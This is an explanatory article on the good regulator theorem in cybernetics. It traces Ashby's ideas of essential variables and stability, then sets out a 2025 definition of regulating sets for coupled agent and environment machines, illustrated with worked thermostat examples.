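# The Good Regulator Theorem: When an Agent Can Keep a System Within Good States Indefinitely

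## Regulation, and the question of whether it needs a model

Regulation means keeping a quantity within limits while outside influences disturb it. A thermostat regulates the temperature of a room, and a warm-blooded animal regulates its body temperature. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published what became known as the good regulator theorem, from which they concluded that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system. Researchers still disagree about whether this conclusion holds and what "model" should mean, and a 2025 theorem of the same name uses a different meaning of the word.

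A thermostat shows how little machinery regulation can require. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) traced the chain of causes in a gas-heated bath. The temperature of the bath changes the size of a capsule, the capsule moves a lever, the lever turns a gas tap, and the tap sets the size of the flame that heats the bath. When the links are connected correctly, the flame grows if the bath is too cold and shrinks if it is too hot. If the bath is set to 37 °C and something pushes it to 40 °C, an observer can predict that the temperature will stay between, say, 36 °C and 40 °C from then on. If one link is reversed, the same parts drive the temperature away from the setting, and an observer can predict no limit below the melting point of the solder. Ashby concluded that stability is a property of the whole loop rather than of any part.

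An animal regulates its temperature in more ways than a thermostat does. When its body overheats, the skin flushes, sweat evaporates and the metabolism slows. When it is cold, it shivers, its hairs or feathers stand up and trap air, and adrenaline raises the metabolic rate. Several of these responses depend on the surroundings. Sweating, for example, does not cool the body if the air is already saturated. Animals can also act before their temperature has deviated, whereas a simple thermostat has to wait for an error. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, describe a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. A thermometer in its brain shows the temperature rising without first falling, because nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body responds before the blood has cooled.

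In both cases, regulation requires that the temperature stay within close limits and that those limits be the desired ones, as Ashby explained in a passage reproduced in Inquiry Into Inquiry's *Regulation In Biological Systems* (2019). A heating system that held a bedroom at a steady 5 °C would meet only the first requirement, so somebody has to specify which temperatures are good. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that should keep a room between 19 °C and 25 °C. The good range there applies to the regulator's environment, whereas for the animal it applies to the regulator itself.

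### Ashby, essential variables and the viability boundary

Ashby (1903–1972) was an English psychiatrist who trained at Cambridge and at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London. For years he treated his theoretical work as a private hobby, recording it in journals that came to 7,189 pages. That work made him a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of communication and automatic control in machines and living things. In 1948, as director of research at Barnwood House Hospital in Gloucester, he built the homeostat, four interconnected electrical units with a magnet on top of each. When someone pushed the magnets aside, the machine could bring them back to their central positions. He moved to Illinois in 1960 and retired in 1970, the year he and Conant published their paper.

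In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby tried to explain how a nervous system that works like a machine can produce behaviour that suits the animal's needs. For this he wanted a definition of survival that an experimenter could apply. He observed that some of an animal's variables matter far more than others. A man can have his hair cut from four inches to one without harm, but a fall in his systolic blood pressure from 120 to 30 mm of mercury will soon kill him. Ashby called variables essential if they bear closely on survival and are linked so that a change in one changes the others. For example, once a rat's pulse has stopped, its breathing will stop too, its body will cool to room temperature and bacteria will multiply in its tissues.

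An experimenter can find the essential variables by disturbing members of a species in various ways and observing the results. After a large change in an inessential variable, the animal returns to roughly its former condition, but a large change in an essential one leads to deviations that keep growing. Ashby admitted that this method ranks variables only roughly by importance and doesn't divide them sharply, but he thought a rough ranking was enough.

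Ashby defined survival as keeping every essential variable within its limits, and called behaviour adaptive if it does this. One of his examples was blood glucose. Below about 0.06 per cent the tissues starve, and above about 0.18 per cent other harm follows. Adrenaline, appetite, insulin, uptake by muscle and skin, and excretion by the kidneys all work to keep the concentration between these limits. Ashby extended the idea to learned behaviour, such as a cat's choice of distance from a fire, and to houses and cars, whose roofs, windows and springs narrow the range of conditions a human body has to endure. He conceded that there is no easy answer to whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes, and said that he was dealing mainly with simpler creatures.

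Ashby then described survival as a form of stability. He called a system's course stable if it starts inside a given region of the system's possible conditions and never leaves it. For an animal, that region is the one in which every essential variable lies within its limits. The system here includes both the organism and its environment, because each continually acts on the other. The line between them is partly a matter of convenience. For example, a mechanic's artificial arm may count as part of the mechanic or as part of the machinery he is struggling with.

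Later researchers named the edge of that region the viability boundary. *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology* (McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer, 2025) describes it for a living cell, using a space with one axis for each essential variable. The viability region contains every combination of values at which the cell counts as alive, and the cell dies if it crosses the boundary. Other variables, such as the cell's location, add axes without changing the boundary's shape. In practice, nobody knows exactly where the boundary lies. Modellers of cells place it using rules of thumb that differ between models, and some real cells have recovered after events in programmed cell death that biologists had considered points of no return.

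An agent that is inside the boundary now also may not stay there. McShaffrey and Beer (2026), in *Viability Space Decomposition*, divide the states in which an agent is alive into those from which it survives indefinitely and those from which its own dynamics carry it over the boundary in a finite time. According to McShaffrey and colleagues, yeast that has glucose but no other nutrient to support growth is in the second group, because it is alive but produces reactive oxygen compounds that will kill it.

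### The slogan of 1970 and the puzzle it raises

The phrase "good regulator" is older than the theorem. Ashby wrote in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) that a good regulator blocks the flow of variety from disturbances to essential variables, a description that doesn't mention a model. Inquiry Into Inquiry's *Cybernetics • Regulation In Biological Systems • Selection 8* (2019) reproduces the passage. By variety Ashby meant, roughly, the number of different conditions that can occur. For example, the outdoor temperature may take forty values in a year, but a good heating system lets only two or three of them appear indoors.

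The title of Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper is its conclusion: "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They had noticed that people were building models of many things they hoped to control, including the air traffic around New York and the hormone balances of pregnant sheep. The builders regarded these models as helpful but optional. Conant and Ashby argued that a model was necessary, so the designer of a regulator for an airport could start on one without fear of wasting time. They also wrote that the brain must model its environment, because it regulates for its owner's survival.

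The abstract limits the title's claim to a regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple", which leaves room for successful regulators that are not models. People remembered the title, and the idea spread into control theory and cognitive science. It still has a place in the study of complex systems, where Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* reinterprets the paper in light of later work on information and nonlinear dynamics.

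Yet many things regulate without a model that anyone can identify. The gas thermostat has a capsule, a lever and a tap, and none of them looks like a description of the bath or of how it loses heat. Virgo and colleagues cite more cases from artificial life, the field that studies lifelike behaviour in simulations and machines. These include Valentino Braitenberg's vehicles, simple imagined carts in which sensors drive the motors directly, and simulated agents that Randall Beer has analysed. The vehicles and agents apparently do their tasks without an internal model, so two lines of research, both descended from Ashby's work, seem to have led to opposite conclusions.

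Not everyone accepts that the thermostat is a counterexample. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the view that computation is enough for a mind, grants that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature "in the relevant sense", and adds that no one concludes from this that it is conscious. The first point has some merit, because the size of the capsule varies with the temperature, so anyone who measured the capsule could work out how warm the bath was. But a mercury column also varies with temperature and regulates nothing, and if that is enough to count as a model, a designer learns very little from the slogan. A much stronger kind of model could predict how fast the bath will cool if the flame goes out, which the capsule cannot do. Conant and Ashby were aware of the danger, and remarked that one might seem able to make almost any assertion true, including their own title,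 by adjusting the definitions.

The slogan thus depends as much on what counts as good regulation as on what counts as a model. This section first describes the condition under which a combined system of agent and environment can stay within good states forever, which Virgo and colleagues use as their definition of a good regulator, and the ways to test for it. It then covers the theorems about models, from the 1970 theorem to the 2025 one.

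### States, probabilities and homomorphisms

A toy thermostat illustrates most of the terms. Time passes in steps, and the room's temperature is always a whole number of degrees. The room warms by one degree per step while the heater is on and cools by one while it is off. After each change, the thermostat switches the heater on if the temperature is 19 or lower and off if it is 21 or higher. At 20, it leaves the heater as it was.

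A state is a complete description of the system at one moment, enough to fix what it does next given its inputs. Ashby defined it more broadly, according to *W. Ross Ashby's An Introduction to Cybernetics Notes*, as any well-defined condition that an observer can recognise if it occurs again. In the toy system, a state in the stricter sense consists of the temperature and the heater setting together, for example (20, on). The temperature alone is not enough, because a room at 20 degrees may be about to warm or cool.

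The update map is a function h from W to W, where W is the set of all states, and it takes each state to the next one. For the thermostat, h(20, on) = (21, off), h(21, off) = (20, off), h(20, off) = (19, on), and h(19, on) = (20, on), and then the cycle repeats. Real thermostats often settle into a small, regular oscillation like this. The system is deterministic, since each state has exactly one successor, and it moves in discrete steps. Virgo and colleagues consider only systems of this kind, while McShaffrey and Beer use differential equations, in which time is continuous.

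A subset of W is a collection of states that all belong to W. The four states of the cycle form one subset, and the states with temperatures from 19 to 21 form a larger one that contains all four. The notation A ⊆ B means that every member of A is also a member of B.

Some of the theorems allow for chance. A probability distribution gives each possible outcome a number from 0 to 1, with the numbers adding up to 1. Entropy measures, in bits, how spread out the distribution is. For outcomes z with probabilities p(z),

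H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes and an outcome of probability 0 contributes nothing. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47, and a certain outcome has 0. Conant and Ashby judged a regulator by how small it makes the entropy of the outcomes. They liked the measure because it works even where an observer can only sort outcomes into kinds, such as the species of fish in a trawl. It is blind, however, to which outcome occurs. The bedroom that stays at exactly 5 °C has an entropy of 0.

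A Bayesian posterior is the probability that someone should give to a possibility after taking new evidence into account; the probability before the evidence is the prior. Suppose a window is open on 20 days in 100, and a draught sensor gives a signal on 90 per cent of the days when it is open and on 10 per cent of the days when it is shut. In 100 days the sensor will give about 18 signals with the window open and 8 with it shut. After a signal, the probability that the window is open therefore rises from a prior of 20 per cent to a posterior of 18/26, or about 69 per cent. In general, Bayes' theorem gives the posterior as

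P(open | signal) = P(signal | open) × P(open) / P(signal).

A homomorphism is a map from one system to another that preserves how states change, though it may merge several states into one. If we record only whether the temperature in the toy thermostat's four-state cycle is 20, the record alternates between "20" and "not 20". This is a two-state system with a definite rule of its own, so the merging is a homomorphism. If we instead record only whether the heater is on, "on" is sometimes followed by "on" and sometimes by "off". The current entry doesn't determine the next, so this merging is not a homomorphism. A map f from a system with update map h to a system with update map g is a homomorphism if f(h(w)) = g(f(w)) for every state w. This means that updating and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then updating. If f merges nothing and reaches every state of the second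 system, it is an isomorphism, and the two systems differ only in the names of their states. In Conant and Ashby's approach, a model is roughly the simplified system that such a map produces, and the thing it models is the original system.

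## An agent is a good regulator if some good states are never left

An update map takes a whole system from each state to the next, but by itself it doesn't distinguish a thermostat from the room it heats. Virgo and colleagues, who presented their definition of a good regulator at the Artificial Life Conference in October 2025, therefore start by describing the agent and the environment separately. They then derive the update map from how the two affect each other, and finally define regulation.

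### The agent and the environment as two machines

An agent acts on its environment and senses it. Let A be the set of actions that the agent can take in one step, and S the set of values that its sensors can have. Virgo and colleagues describe the agent as a Moore machine, which consists of:

- a set X of states;
- a readout function r from X to A, which gives the action that the agent takes in each state;
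- an update function u from X × S to X, which gives the agent's next state from its present state and the sensor value it receives.

Here X × S means the set of all pairs (x, s) with x in X and s in S. The environment is a Mealy machine, which has a set Y of states and a single evolution function e from Y × A to Y × S. The function e takes the environment's current state and the agent's action, and returns the environment's next state and the value that reaches the agent's sensors. If the agent moves, its position can be part of the environment's state.

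A slightly simpler version of the toy thermostat shows what these functions do. The room behaves as before, but after each change in temperature the thermostat now switches the heater on if the new temperature is 20 or less and off if it is 21 or more. The agent therefore has two states, on and off. Its action is simply the heater setting, so r(on) = on and r(off) = off. The environment's state is the temperature y, and

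e(y, on) = (y + 1, y + 1),  e(y, off) = (y − 1, y − 1).

Each pair contains the same number twice because the sensor reads the new temperature exactly. In general, a sensor can show much less than the environment's full state. For example, if the room had a window, y might include whether the window was open, while the sensor still showed only the temperature.

The agent's update function is

u(x, s) = on if s ≤ 20, and off if s ≥ 21.

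Here u doesn't depend on the old setting x. It did in the earlier version of the thermostat, which kept its old setting when the temperature was 20 degrees. This is why u generally depends on the agent's state as well as the sensor value.

A machine, as Virgo and colleagues use the word, need not compute anything. A readout only describes how the agent's condition affects its surroundings, and an update is only a change in that condition. The governor of a steam engine, one of Ashby's examples, is as much a machine in this sense as a computer is. The engine spins a pair of weights, which swing further apart as it speeds up, and this moves the throttle to let less steam through. If the governor is the agent, X is the set of possible separations between the weights, r gives the throttle position for each separation, and u gives the new separation from the old one and the speed of the engine.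 A real governor moves continuously, so a description in steps is an approximation.

### How the two machines form one system

Suppose that the agent is in state x and the environment is in state y. One step of the combined system then goes as follows:

1. The agent takes the action r(x).
2. The environment responds to that action. Its evolution function gives e(y, r(x)) = (y′, s), where y′ is its next state and s is the sensor value.
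3. The agent receives s and moves to the state u(x, s).

Putting these together gives the update map of the combined system, whose states are the pairs (x, y):

h(x, y) = (u(x, s), y′), where (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)).

For example, if the heater is on and the room is at 20 degrees, the action is "on" and the room warms to 21. The sensor then reads 21 and the thermostat switches off, so h(on, 20) = (off, 21). The agent's state now comes first in the pair, as in X × Y.

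Nothing enters the combined system from outside. A cold wind or a visitor who opens the window can disturb the room only if the wind or visitor is part of the environment's state and e determines when the disturbance comes. This is a strong idealisation, but it gives each starting state exactly one future, which makes the question of what happens forever precise.

The order of events within a step explains why there are two kinds of machine. A Mealy machine's output depends on its input, so if both parts were Mealy machines, each would need the other's output before it could produce its own, and the step could not begin. A Moore machine's output depends on its state alone, so the agent can act first. Virgo and colleagues regard this as a convenience and say that nothing about a Moore machine is especially agent-like. They could have made both parts Moore machines with a slight loss of generality,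 or exchanged the two kinds with small changes to the rest of the theory. (In some later passages of their paper, e appears with A and S exchanged. This must be a slip, because the coupling formula gives e an action as its input.)

### Why the good set contains combined states

A thermostat's good states are states of its environment, while an animal's are states of the animal itself. Virgo and colleagues cover both cases by defining the good set G as a subset of X × Y, the states of the combined system. If only the environment matters, G contains every pair (x, y) in which y is good. If only the agent matters, G contains every pair in which x is good. McShaffrey and colleagues likewise extend a cell's viability region across all its possible locations.

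For the toy thermostat, let G contain every state with a temperature from 19 to 22. The heater can be on or off at each of these four temperatures, so G has eight states.

A set of combined states can also express standards that depend on both the agent and the environment. A landlord might consider it wasteful to heat a room already at 22 degrees. He could remove (on, 22) from G and keep (off, 22), which he could not do with a list of good temperatures or a list of good heater settings.

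According to Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's theory of autopoiesis, organisms do more than keep variables within limits. They also continually maintain the organisation that makes them living things. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge this view but leave the difficult task of describing it mathematically to others. Their framework starts with a fixed list of agent states, some of which can be marked as dead, but it doesn't explain how a living agent comes to exist as a distinct thing with states of its own.

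### Regulating sets

Whether the system stays in G usually depends on both where it starts and how it moves. Virgo and colleagues handle this with forward-closed sets. A set V of states is forward-closed if h(v) is in V for every v in V, so a system that is in V never leaves it. For example, the set of all states from which a system approaches a particular unchanging state is forward-closed.

In their definition, the agent is a good regulator if there is a set R of combined states that is:

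1. non-empty;
2. forward-closed;
3. a subset of G.

They call such a set a regulating set. A system that starts in R stays in R, and therefore in G, because R lies inside G.

The thermostat has a regulating set with only two members, (on, 20) and (off, 21). The table shows what happens to these two states and two others in G after one step.

| State now | New temperature, which the sensor reads | Next state | Is the next state in G? |
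|---|---|---|---|
| (on, 20) | 21 | (off, 21) | yes |
| (off, 21) | 20 | (on, 20) | yes |
| (on, 22) | 23 | (off, 23) | no |
| (off, 19) | 18 | (on, 18) | no |

The system moves from (on, 20) to (off, 21) and then back, so it alternates between these two states forever. The set R = {(on, 20), (off, 21)} is non-empty and forward-closed, and both states in it have temperatures between 19 and 22. The thermostat is therefore a good regulator. But the system leaves G in one step from (on, 22), because the heater warms the room before the thermostat can respond, and from (off, 19), because the room cools before the thermostat can respond.

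All three conditions are necessary. The empty set is forward-closed, since it has no state from which the system could leave, and it is a subset of every G, so every agent would be a good regulator if R could be empty. The set of all combined states is non-empty and forward-closed, but it isn't a subset of G because it includes rooms at 50 degrees. G is a non-empty subset of itself, but it isn't forward-closed, as the last two rows of the table show.

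A regulating set can't contain a state from which the system leaves G, even briefly. After one step from (on, 22), the room is at 23 degrees with the heater off. It cools to 22 and then to 21, and from then on the system alternates between the two states of R. The system spends only one step outside G, but (on, 22) still can't belong to a regulating set. This may seem too strict for a bedroom, but it is reasonable for an organism if the edge of G is the boundary between life and death. McShaffrey and colleagues criticise models that predict a cell's fate only from the condition in which it finally settles, because the cell may break its physiological limits and die on the way there, even if the model's equations lead back to a healthy state.

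An agent fails the test if every state in G eventually leads out of it. The toy thermostat fails if somebody reverses its connections, so that it switches off at 20 degrees or less and on at 21 or more. After one step from any starting state, the heater is either on in a room at 21 or more, or off in a room at 20 or less. If it is on, it stays on and the temperature rises without limit; if it is off, it stays off and the temperature falls without limit. Every starting state therefore leads out of the range from 19 to 22, so no regulating set exists.

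### Ashby's stable region

Forward-closure is close to stability in *Design for a Brain*. Ashby called a system's course, or line of behaviour, stable if it never leaves the region in which it starts. He called the system's behaviour within a region stable if every line that starts there is stable. Virgo and colleagues call such a region forward-closed, though they divide time into steps.

Ashby insisted that we can't say whether a system is stable until we specify a region. He imagined a photograph of a ball rolling down a corrugated surface from a ridge towards a trough. The ball seems unstable because it is leaving the ridge, and stable because it is approaching the trough. An observer can resolve this by marking a region on either side of the trough and asking whether a ball that starts there ever leaves. The regulating set has a similar role in the 2025 definition, since a system that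 is bound to leave one set of states may stay in another forever.

Ashby later gave a version for systems that move in steps. He called a set of states stable if the system's transformation never takes a state in the set to one outside it, which is the same as forward-closure. One of his examples was a pair of states that change into each other, as (on, 20) and (off, 21) do. He used the same idea to define survival for a mouse that meets a cat. Some of the mouse's possible states count as "living mouse", and the mouse is skilled enough to always survive if the encounter takes every living state to a living state.

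The skilled mouse meets a higher standard than the 2025 definition requires. For that mouse the whole set of living states is closed, whereas a good regulator needs only some non-empty part of G to be closed. A single line of behaviour that starts at a state w and never leaves G is enough, because the states it passes through, w, h(w), h(h(w)) and so on, form a non-empty, forward-closed subset of G. Conversely, every member of a regulating set starts a line that never leaves G. The 2025 definition is therefore equivalent to saying that at least one line of behaviour in G is stable in Ashby's sense.

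This makes the definition very easy to satisfy in some cases. A cone balanced perfectly on its point, a standard example of unstable equilibrium, never changes state, so that state alone is a forward-closed set. If an observer counts the upright position as good, any agent that leaves the cone alone is a good regulator, although the slightest push would topple the cone. Ashby had such disturbances in mind, as when something pushes a gas-heated bath to 40 °C. He called a repeating cycle stable only if neighbouring lines lead into it, whereas a regulating set does not have to attract nearby states.

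The framework can account for disturbances if we look for a regulating set that also contains the states they would lead to. For example, a disturbance that cools the room by one degree turns (on, 20) into (on, 19). The room then warms to 20 and the heater stays on, so the system returns to its cycle without leaving G, and {(on, 19), (on, 20), (off, 21)} is also a regulating set. But the framework doesn't specify which disturbances to consider, and calling an agent a good regulator implies nothing about how it handles them.

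### The agent is given and need not be the best

Engineers usually start with an environment and a goal, and look for a controller that achieves the goal. Virgo and colleagues instead take the agent, the environment and the good set as given. They call this combination a "regulation situation" rather than a regulation problem because nobody is looking for a controller. Conant and Ashby also took the regulator and the system as given.

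Viability theory studies how to keep a changing system within a desired set of states. Its central concept is the viability kernel, which contains every state from which at least one policy keeps the system in the desired set indefinitely. From any state outside the kernel, the system eventually leaves the desired set whatever the policy. *Viability and Resilience of Languages in Competition* applies the theory to the survival of two languages in one society, with a desired set that represents their safe coexistence.

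The two questions can have different answers in the toy room, because the viability kernel depends on what a suitable controller could achieve, while a regulating set depends on what this particular thermostat does. A room at 19 degrees is in the kernel because somebody could turn the heater on and then alternate between heating and cooling. But in the state (off, 19), the thermostat lets the room cool to 18. The thermostat never enters that state by following its own rule, since it switches the heater on whenever the room reaches 19, but it could start there if someone installed it in a cold room with the heater off.

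Neither approach requires the best possible control, unlike an earlier definition of an agent by two of the same researchers. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) also describes an agent as a Moore machine, but one whose state can change partly by chance. The machine counts as an agent only together with an interpretation under which it solves a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, an agent's actions influence a hidden state and bring rewards, and a solution is a rule for acting that maximizes the expected reward.

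In that definition, optimality was relative to a model of the world that the interpretation attributed to the machine. The model could be wrong, so a machine could act optimally under it and still do badly in its real environment. Biehl and Virgo required optimality to make their definition precise, and did not argue that all agents are rational. Under the 2025 definition, the agent has to stay within the good set when coupled to a particular environment, though a better agent may exist. For example, a thermostat passes as long as the temperature stays in range, even if it wastes fuel or lets the room vary between 19 and 22 degrees when another thermostat would hold it between 20 and 21.

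Because this definition doesn't require an agent to be optimal, a theorem about whether regulation requires a model can cover every agent with a regulating set, including the many animals and machines that do a task clumsily or wastefully but adequately. This makes it harder to find exceptions to the theorem. By contrast, Conant and Ashby's conclusion applied only to regulators that are as successful and as simple as possible.

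### The observer supplies the good set

The functions r, u and e describe how things behave, so an experimenter could in principle check them. No similar experiment could check G, the set of good states. An experimenter who studies only a room and its thermostat can learn that the room stays between 19 and 22 degrees, but not that it should. Virgo and colleagues therefore treat G as something that an observer brings to the system. If the agent is a robot and the observer is its designer, G is part of the specification. If the agent is an animal and the observer is a biologist, G may be a useful fiction that stands in for a hypothesis about the animal's evolutionary history.

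Whether a machine is a good regulator depends on which states the observer counts as good. The toy thermostat isn't a good regulator for an observer who accepts only exactly 20 degrees, because the temperature changes at every step. The reversed thermostat is a good regulator for someone who wants a cold store and counts every temperature of 20 or below as good. Once its heater is off in a room at 20 or less, it stays off, and those states form a regulating set.

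One might object that an observer does not get to choose an organism's good set, because an animal is alive or dead whatever anyone thinks. Virgo and colleagues allow for this view, suggesting that a theorist might define G as all the states in which the system still exists. In current practice, however, modellers set the boundary by rules of thumb. In one simulation of the bacterium *E. coli* that McShaffrey and colleagues describe, a cell dies when a hole in its membrane passes a critical size, while some models of tumours treat tissue as dead when oxygen falls below a threshold. Other models use the share of certain molecules that the cell's self-destruction enzymes have cut. A share of 100 per cent clearly means death, but it is unclear what intermediate values mean. McShaffrey and colleagues hope eventually to derive the boundary from a cell's own organisation, which would reduce the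 observer's freedom to choose G for living things.

The observer's role also explains why the definition calls only the agent a good regulator. Apart from the difference between Moore and Mealy machines, the conditions on G and R treat the two parts of the system alike, so one could almost as well say that the room regulates the thermostat. Virgo and colleagues reply that calling the agent a regulator expresses what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called an intentional stance, in which an observer treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Here the observer regards one part as an agent whose goal is G, and in their later theorem the observer also attributes beliefs to it.

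The observer also has to choose a regulating set, because there may be several. The set {(on, 20), (off, 21)} is enough to prove that the toy thermostat is a good regulator, and checking a small set like this can be much easier than finding the largest regulating set, which is the union of them all. But it doesn't show whether a room can safely start at 22 degrees with the heater off, which anyone installing the thermostat in such a room would want to know.

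## Finding every state from which the system stays good

A simple procedure finds every state from which the system stays in G forever, so an installer can use it to check whether (off, 22) is a safe starting state. The procedure also tests whether an agent is a good regulator, since it leaves no states if the agent isn't one.

### When a regulating set exists

A regulating set exists exactly when there is at least one state from which the system never leaves G. In terms of Ashby's stable lines of behaviour, the states on a line that never leaves G form a regulating set, and every state in a regulating set starts such a line.

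In a finite system, this means that G must contain a complete cycle. Suppose that G has N states and that the system starts at w and never leaves G. The sequence w, h(w), …, hᴺ(w), where hᴺ(w) is the state after N steps, has N + 1 entries, all in G, so at least one state appears twice. Each state has only one successor, so the system must repeat the steps between those two appearances forever. Conversely, any cycle inside G is a regulating set. Running the system for N steps is therefore enough to test a starting state, since by then the system has either left G or repeated a state. For the toy thermostat, eight steps are enough.

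A system with infinitely many states can stay in G without repeating a state. For example, if the environment included a clock that counted the steps without limit, no combined state would recur, but the temperature could still stay between 19 and 22 degrees.

A regulating set lets us prove that a system can stay in G forever by checking only single steps. Computer scientists use the same method to prove that a program never reaches an error. They look for an inductive invariant, which is a condition that holds when the program starts, that every step preserves, and that rules out the error. Suppose a program starts with x = 0 and keeps adding 2, and the error is x = 7. The condition "x is not 7" holds at the start, but a step doesn't always preserve it, because 5 leads to 7. "x is even" is an inductive invariant. Here the numbers other than 7 correspond to G, and the even numbers to R. An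 invariant has to include the program's actual starting state, while a regulating set only has to include at least one state.

### Removing the states that lead out of G

The union of any number of regulating sets is also a regulating set. It is non-empty and lies inside G because the same is true of each original set. Any state v in the union belongs to one of the original sets, and the successor of v is in that set, so it is in the union too. The union of all regulating sets is therefore the largest regulating set. It contains exactly the states whose whole future lies in G, because the future of each such state is a regulating set. There is often no smallest regulating set, because G can contain two separate cycles, which have no state in common.

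The following procedure finds the largest regulating set of a finite system:

1. Start with all the states in G.
2. Remove every state whose successor is not among the states that remain.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round removes nothing.

In symbols, G₀ = G, and Gₙ₊₁ contains each state w in Gₙ for which h(w) is also in Gₙ.

The procedure never removes a member of a regulating set R. All of R is in G₀. If all of R is in Gₙ, the successor of each member is in R and therefore in Gₙ, so the next round keeps all of R. When a round removes nothing, the successor of each remaining state also remains, so the remaining set is forward-closed. If it isn't empty, it is the largest regulating set. Each earlier round removes at least one state, so the procedure has to stop. If a state is removed in round k, the system takes k steps to leave G from that state.

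For the toy thermostat, the procedure's first round removes (on, 22), because the room then warms to 23, and (off, 19), because it then cools to 18. The second round removes nothing, so six of the eight states remain. All six lead to the cycle between (on, 20) and (off, 21). The installer can safely start in (off, 22) because it is one of the six.

A small change to the thresholds gives a very different result. Suppose the thermostat switches the heater on at 19 degrees or below, switches it off at 23 or above, and otherwise leaves it as it was. An engineer might choose these thresholds to make the heater switch less often. The procedure now runs as follows.

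| Round | States that it removes | Where they lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (on, 22) and (off, 19) | (off, 23) and (on, 18), both outside G |
| 2 | (on, 21) | (on, 22) |
| 3 | (on, 20) | (on, 21) |
| 4 | (on, 19) | (on, 20) |
| 5 | (off, 20) | (on, 19) |
| 6 | (off, 21) | (off, 20) |
| 7 | (off, 22) | (off, 21) |

No states remain after seven rounds, so this thermostat is not a good regulator. The system settles into a cycle of eight states, of which only (off, 23) is outside G. From (off, 22), the temperature stays in range for six steps and leaves it on the seventh, so someone who watched only six steps would see nothing wrong. The thermostat would be a good regulator if it switched off at 22 instead of 23, because the system would then have a cycle of six states inside G. It would also be one if the observer accepted 23 degrees.

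In an infinite system, the rounds may never end. *Viability and Capturability* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011) discusses a system whose state is a single number x, with the update map h(x) = 5x(1 − x). Let the good set be all the numbers from 0 to 1. The first round removes every number between about 0.276 and 0.724, because the successor of each is greater than 1. The second round removes two shorter intervals that map into this gap, and every later round removes more. The infinitely many numbers that survive every round form a Cantor set, which contains no intervals. They are still exactly the numbers from which the system stays good forever, since surviving n rounds means staying in the good set for at least n steps.

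One state from which the system stays good is 0.8, where it never changes. If the system starts at 0.801 instead, it leaves the good set on the sixth step. Rounding errors can likewise push a simulation out of the good set, even when the true system would stay in it. Aubin and colleagues point out that a computer can run only a finite number of steps, and that a system may behave well for all of them and fail later. In a system with finitely many states, an experimenter can wait for a state to repeat, but here that may never happen.

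In the differential equation corresponding to this example, x changes continuously at the rate 5x(1 − x) and stays in the range from 0 to 1 if it starts there. Dividing time into steps can therefore give the wrong answer about a continuous system if the steps are too large.

### Disturbances

The procedure can allow for disturbances if we let each state have several possible successors. A state then survives a round only if all its possible successors are among the states that remain. Suppose that a draught may lower the temperature by one extra degree in any step, before the sensor reads it. The original toy thermostat now loses (off, 20) as well as (on, 22) and (off, 19), because a room at 20 degrees with the heater off might cool to 18. The other five states remain:

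| State now | Next state without a draught | Next state with a draught |
|---|---|---|
| (on, 19) | (on, 20) | (on, 19) |
| (on, 20) | (off, 21) | (on, 20) |
| (on, 21) | (off, 22) | (off, 21) |
| (off, 21) | (on, 20) | (on, 19) |
| (off, 22) | (off, 21) | (on, 20) |

The system stays within these five states no matter when the draughts come, even if one comes at every step. The cycle {(on, 20), (off, 21)} is no longer closed, because a draught can take (off, 21) to (on, 19).

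A timer could instead switch the heater on and off at alternate steps, ignoring the temperature. In a room without draughts, the timer and the thermostat have the same largest regulating set, which contains six states. With one-degree draughts, the thermostat's set shrinks to five states, while the timer's becomes empty.

No agent without a working sensor could guarantee that the draughty room stays between 19 and 22 degrees. Such an agent performs the same series of actions whether or not there are draughts. After four steps, a room with a draught at every step would be four degrees colder than a room with none. The range is only three degrees wide, so at least one of the rooms would be outside it.

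The guarantee covers only the disturbances the observer has included. If a draught could lower the temperature by two extra degrees, the procedure would remove all eight of the thermostat's states in three rounds. Virgo and colleagues consider only systems in which each state has one successor. They say extending their results to systems with several possible successors and no probabilities would be straightforward, but they describe the extension to systems with probabilities as "not obvious".

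### Chance

When transitions are random, the probability of staying in G forever can be zero. Suppose that from every state in G, whatever has happened before, the next step has at least a 0.1 per cent chance of taking the system out. The chance of staying in G for n steps is then at most 0.999ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. This bound is about 37 per cent for 1,000 steps (less than 17 hours if each step lasts a minute) and less than 0.7 per cent for 5,000 steps.

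The argument works only if the risk of leaving the good states never falls below some fixed minimum above zero. If the risk shrinks quickly enough, the system may stay in those states forever. For example, if the risk is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, the chance of never leaving is exactly one half.

The risk from a rare disturbance can accumulate over many steps. Suppose each step has a one per cent chance of a two-degree draught, independently of the other steps. From some states, the thermostat has no chance of leaving G on the next step. But from every state in G, the chance of leaving within three steps is at least one per cent. The chance of staying in G for 300 steps is therefore at most 0.99¹⁰⁰, again about 37 per cent.

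The same reasoning applies to any finite system whose probabilities don't change over time. If the procedure for disturbances keeps some states, the system can stay among them with certainty. If it removes all N states in G, each state has a possible path out of G that takes at most N steps. Let p be the smallest probability of leaving G within N steps from any of these states. Since there are finitely many states, p is greater than zero. The chance of staying in G for kN steps is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows. When the procedure removes every state, it makes more sense to specify a period, such as a year, and an acceptable risk of leaving G during it.

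### Designing an agent instead of testing one

So far the agent's state has determined its actions. When a designer can choose the actions instead, the procedure removes a state only if every available action fails. In the toy room without draughts, the designer can start with the four temperatures from 19 to 22 degrees. Heating works at 19, cooling works at 22, and either works at 20 and 21. The procedure removes nothing, so all four temperatures are in the viability kernel, the set of states from which some choice of actions keeps the system within the desired range.

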